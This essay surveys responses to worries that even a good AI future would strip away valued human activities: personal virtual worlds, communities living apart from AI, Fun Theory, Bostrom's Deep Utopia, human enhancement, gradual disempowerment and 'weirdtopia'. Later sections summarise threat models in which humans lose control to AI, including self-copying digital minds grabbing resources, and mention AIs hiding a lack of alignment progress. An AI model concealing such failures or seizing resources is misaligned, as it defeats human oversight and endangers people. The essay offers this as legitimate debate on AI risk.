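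One reader told Jurkovic to say he doesn't *want* to raise a family because of AI, rather than that he won't get to. Parents have always raised children for a world unlike their own, and this reader gave superintelligence only a 1% chance of arriving within 20 years. That looks far too low after what AI did in mathematics in 2026. Jurkovic put the chance at about 85% within his lifetime, with about a two-thirds chance of doom, so they mostly disagreed about forecasts.

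Another reader asked what the average was an average of. This reader wouldn't stake a billion-dollar fortune on a coin flip, even to win two billion more, because the loss would matter more than the gain. The same may be true of years of life, in which case Jurkovic's fear of the button isn't obviously a mistake.

Someone else asked why Jurkovic couldn't wait for the utopia and have children then, since they would presumably adapt to it better than he would. This is a good question because much of his sadness is about the likelihood that everyone dies, and if they don't, he may lose only the familiar setting for family life. Cohen's argument doesn't help him much either, because the family never existed, so there is nothing to preserve. But people do mourn children they never had, so perhaps having been attached to a plan is enough to make grief reasonable.

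The most interesting objection came from a reader who argued that anticipatory grief, felt before an expected loss, can make sense now, but that once a utopia has arrived, only gratitude or perhaps nostalgia will. The reader's reason was that people can currently see the things that will never be, but not the better things that will replace them. Bostrom and Ord mention evidence that people systematically overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last, which fits this argument.

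So Grace and Jurkovic might well mind the change less than they expect. But getting over a loss doesn't show there was nothing to grieve for. A widow who later remarries happily wasn't wrong to grieve for her first husband. The objection also depends on the utopia arriving, and Jurkovic thinks it more likely that everyone will be dead.

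## What a good outcome would have to preserve

Several people in the thread described specific good futures. To answer Grace, such a future would need to keep most of the activities on her list, preserve people's relations with one another, and be lasting. None of the proposals clearly meets all three conditions.

### Worlds built to taste

A user called Roko made the simplest proposal, that anyone with enough money or power could live in a personalised environment. Grace objected that some preferences involve other people or the world. Roko answered that most people don't ultimately care about anything so abstract and would be happy in their own version of *The Truman Show*, the film about a man whose home town is secretly a television set. Roko would gladly never see almost all of humanity again, and added that you could take along anyone who agreed to come.

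A personal world preserves activities quite well. You could write, build a house or solve puzzles that nobody has spoiled. You could also be a doctor to simulated villagers, although Jurkovic's worry about simulated children applies to them too. Either they feel nothing, in which case nobody benefits from your help, or somebody has created people who fall ill so that you can feel useful.

Roko concedes a lot by saying that you could take people along. If you want to live in a mountain village and your two closest friends prefer a space station and ancient Rome, you can live apart and visit, or you can compromise on a world that isn't quite to anyone's taste, as people already do. Many of the most popular invented worlds today, such as Fortnite, are full of other players.

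Another commenter predicted that most people would choose virtual worlds and might have their brains altered to forget that these weren't real. Forgetting would remove any sense of pointlessness, but it would also stop people from noticing if something went wrong outside, which matters because a personal world lasts only as long as somebody keeps the machines running. The middle-aged commenter would nonetheless choose a "grand theme park" of experience machines over the present world with all its sorrows.

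### Living apart from AI

One commenter's friend suggested that AI could operate somewhere else while people went on with basically normal lives, except that death would be optional and AI would sometimes help with hard coordination problems. A user called Tachikoma described an opt-in version, in which AIs would leave existing civilisation alone, build a new one in Antarctica or in space, and invite anyone who wanted to join.

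In principle, this keeps nearly everything Grace lists. If no AI is available to do your tax return, your friend is useful again. But everybody would know the AI was there, and some people would be tempted to cheat, for example by secretly asking for extra IQ points. A user called Viliam, who gave that example, suggested that humanity might split into bubbles that change at different speeds, with AI guarding the boundaries. Anyone in a bubble could ask the AI for the theory of everything, but the AI would then stop them from spoiling it for the others.

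That might stop people from cheating, but they could still leave. The commenter whose friend made the suggestion could almost support it, but was afraid that the people they loved might change quickly and radically. Suppose a town agrees to live without AI, and each year 5% of the remaining residents leave for the AI civilisation. After 14 years, more than half of the original residents have left. Anyone who stayed for the sake of the community has lost most of it, even though nobody broke the agreement or forced anyone to do anything.

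Outsiders are a danger too. When someone imagined whole nations banning AI, another user replied that no countries renounce firearms, because countries with firearms "ate" the ones without. That is a bit too strong, since Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, though it does have armed police and a defence treaty with the United States. A society without AI would presumably need a powerful protector as well, and its way of life would last only as long as the protector wanted it to.

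### Keeping life difficult

In 2008 and 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, wrote a series of essays called Fun Theory about what would make a very advanced future worth living in. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry, *Fun Theory*, describes the worry that no challenges or fun will remain if superhuman machines take care of every need. Yudkowsky's answer, in *High Challenge*, is that people should replace low-quality work with high-quality work rather than eliminate challenge. A good video game is fun to play as well as to win, and making it easier doesn't always improve it. He also thinks people can reasonably value how they reach a goal as well as the goal itself, as when someone wants to climb a mountain and not just take a helicopter to the top.

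This would preserve skill, learning and making things, much as rules preserve chess, but perhaps nobody would need the results. One reader of "High Challenge" mentioned Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which a man waits on tables in a café although machines could do all the work. A commenter on Grace's post also hoped for something like the Culture. But Yudkowsky complained in "Amputation of Destiny", another essay in the series, that the Culture's godlike Minds leave its humans as minor characters in their own civilisation.

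Yudkowsky's *Building Weirdtopia* describes an odder way to save discovery, in which people keep science secret to avoid spoiling the surprises. Someone you meet may know only very basic science but, like you, will have done revolutionary work in it. Unfortunately, you can't compare notes. This would restore the thrill of new territory, but it would abolish another item on Grace's list, explaining things to people, along with the shared search that Strogatz valued.

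Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts from a world where technology has solved every practical problem. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs to work for a living, from deep redundancy, in which much of what people do in their spare time becomes unnecessary too. There is less reason to exercise if a pill keeps you fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into your head.

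Bostrom thinks that a good deal would survive even this. People could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoyed for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, which are goals that require their own effort, as when a golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by playing. Other purposes come from relationships and traditions. If your sister wants you to sing at her wedding, a robot with a better voice can't take your place. Singing at the wedding preserves more of what is on Grace's list than golf does, because you are useful to somebody without any pretence. But this sort of usefulness has limits, since few people would care whether their brother or a machine did their tax return.

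Technology might also remove people's need for purpose. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten's review of the book objected to engineering people not to feel purposeless instead of finding them something purposeful to do.

If these futures sound unappealing, that is weak evidence against them. Cold Takes' *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* gives reasons almost any utopia would sound that way. A utopia sounds dull because it lacks conflict, homogeneous because it's hard to describe people living in very different ways, and alien because it differs so much from the present.

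### Upgrading people

One commenter asked whether Grace had missed transhumanism, the project of improving human beings through technology. The commenter argued that if being useful mattered to her, an aligned superintelligence would find a way to enhance her abilities and give her a role. Another commenter hoped that brain implants would let people merge with AI and compete with it at writing, explanation and friendship.

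This works only if the human part of the merged mind contributes something, so that the AI would write less well without it. A reader of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a 2025 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, compared an AI that works as a part of its user to prosthetic legs, and an independent agent to somebody carrying you in a sedan chair. The reader admitted that the idea of the first kind was still far from a technical plan.

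Enhancement might also weaken friendships. Viliam pointed out that people build many relationships around differences. One friend makes the jokes, another sympathizes, and another decides when everybody else hesitates. It would be unfair to make people with low IQs stay that way, but people need each other less as they become more alike. When somebody asked why an ideal future should keep this division of labour, Viliam conceded that maybe it shouldn't.

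It is also unclear whether the person who wanted the upgrade would still exist afterwards. Nobody thinks a seven-year-old dies by growing up, although the adult no longer wants most of what the child wanted. But children grow up slowly, among adults who have already done it, and they usually go on loving the same family. If an upgrade let Grace keep up with AI but made her lose interest in her friends, it would have failed her, even if the new Grace was delighted. There is also no obvious place to stop upgrading, because anyone who stopped would fall behind. Cold Takes' *Visualizing Utopia* describes the extreme case, a "maximally radical utopia" where everyone feels as much pleasure as possible at all times and nobody tries to preserve anything of the present.

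### Whether a mediocre future would last

Tamsin Leake, another commenter, thought that a utopia with aligned AI could keep much of what people value, including effort towards things that matter to other real people. Leake also thought that otherwise "we pretty much die-for-sure", and that nothing in between is stable. Joe Collman guessed the same but was less confident. An in-between outcome might last indefinitely, Collman suggested, if an imperfectly aligned system had an imperfect way of correcting itself and correction became easier the further the world strayed from utopia. Collman added that people might not like that outcome.

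Leake replied that it would be a strange coincidence for a society to have exactly enough slack, or room to manoeuvre, to survive and none left over. A society with less than that will die and one with more will improve until it reaches the better utopia, though either may take a long time. This assumes that whoever controls the surplus uses it to make people's lives better, but they could use it to compete with each other instead.

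*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), better known as "Gradual Disempowerment", describes how people could lose control of the surplus without any AI seizing power. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human participation, and that dependence shrinks as AI replaces human work and thought. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to represent its citizens. Economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier step, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work may drift away from what people want before AI agents compete with anyone directly.

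Kulveit and colleagues think this could become effectively irreversible, which would support Grace's fourth premise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. They might still be numerous and prosperous.

Tyler Cowen was unconvinced by the paper, and in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) he asks when humans were ever in control. He argues that any individual has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against them, but that societies hardly ever do this except to extreme criminals. He doubts that AIs in China and America would collude either, and expects "checks and balances forever". But the paper's mechanism doesn't require collusion, just as nobody had to conspire against horses for cars to replace them.

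Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a more damaging objection. When wages disappear, people who own capital will still have an income, AI can invest for them, and governments can tax what the AIs earn. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of the danger, and could probably make a deal to avoid it. So if the AIs are aligned, power is more likely to end up with a small elite than with no humans. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

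He also gives Leake some support. Millions of superintelligent AIs would spend years working on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people. If they were aligned enough to make progress, their successors would be even better aligned. If they weren't, they would make little progress, but people would probably notice unless the AIs were hiding it. He allows that a middling level of alignment might persist anyway.

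Kulveit replied that holding formal power isn't the same as having control. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has very little say over them, and an AI that works for an institution may likewise serve the institution rather than the person who heads it. Someone else objected that English kings didn't lose their power gradually, since Charles I was executed. One of Kulveit's co-authors thought that leaders might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterwards.

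Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include feedback that worsens the trend but none that restrains it. People organise and resist, so the trend might reverse or stop suddenly. That makes a steady decline less likely, but it is not very reassuring, because Jedlička expects serious social conflict.

Davidson's version wouldn't comfort Grace much either, because most people would live on dividends or handouts in a world that a few others ran. He argues that it could be a mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI, given how selfish and incompetent humans are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise allows that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without controlling AI. This is plausible for clean water and safe streets, but it doesn't help people who care about working out how to get things done.

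Raemon, who helps to run LessWrong, has argued that even a fairly smooth transition would probably end badly. Even if AI is moderately nice, defences contain the most dangerous systems, and an agreement reserves the Earth for humans, digital minds can still copy and modify themselves, and only one lineage has to start grabbing resources. Once all the solar system's resources are in use, competition favours the minds that grab the most. He guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that most biological humans would die or die out 10 to 80 years later unless a wise and powerful safeguard was already in place. One reader replied that nobody who saw a steam engine in 1712 could have planned a permanently good future from it, and that trying might have made things worse. That's a good reason to distrust grand safeguards, but it doesn't show that protected communities could survive without one.

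If Leake and Raemon are right, some of the outcomes counted as survival are delayed extinctions, as another commenter also suspected. But a mediocre future that lasted only forty years could still last for the rest of Grace's life.

### Weirdtopia

Mitchell Porter, another commenter, sorted the possible outcomes into extinction, suffering, success and "weirdtopia", and thought Grace was worried about a mixture of suffering and weirdtopia. Raemon replied that, as he understood the word, a weirdtopia is a good world on balance, though people today would find it bizarre or even appalling. A future with poor substitutes for friendship might just be an ordinary dystopia, possibly a subtle one.

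Raemon's usage is closer to Yudkowsky's original. In "Building Weirdtopia", Yudkowsky observes that utopias and dystopias both confirm the moral views you started with. He challenges readers to invent a world that doesn't confirm them but is at least arguably better than the utopia. In "Eutopia is Scary", he describes trying to invent a better world where he would be out of place, as Benjamin Franklin would be today.

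Porter's weirdtopia is darker. Its inhabitants are happy because their world runs according to their values, but those values aren't ours. The inhabitants are us or our descendants, changed by a process we would have refused if we had understood it. He granted that Raemon's definition also covers worlds that satisfy our present values in ways we would reject at first, and he was inclined to count those as successes.

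Much of a modern city would shock Franklin, but he lost a four-year-old son to smallpox, and he wouldn't need new values to be glad that the disease is gone. If a drug made him love the city, his approval wouldn't be evidence that the city is good.

Even so, the fact that we would refuse a future in advance doesn't settle whether it would be bad. Many medieval Christians would have refused any process that led their descendants to lose their faith, and few of those descendants think this loss makes the present a failure. People today may also want their descendants to be free to change their minds for good reasons. By that standard, a world of people very different from us could be a success if argument and experience had changed them, but not if competition had removed everyone who objected. The inhabitants might find it hard to tell which had happened, since they would be content either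 way.

Grace doubted that the replacements would be "actually good, or good for us", and one can be true without the other. For example, a world of contented descendants who had no use for writing or for one another's help might be good but not good for her.
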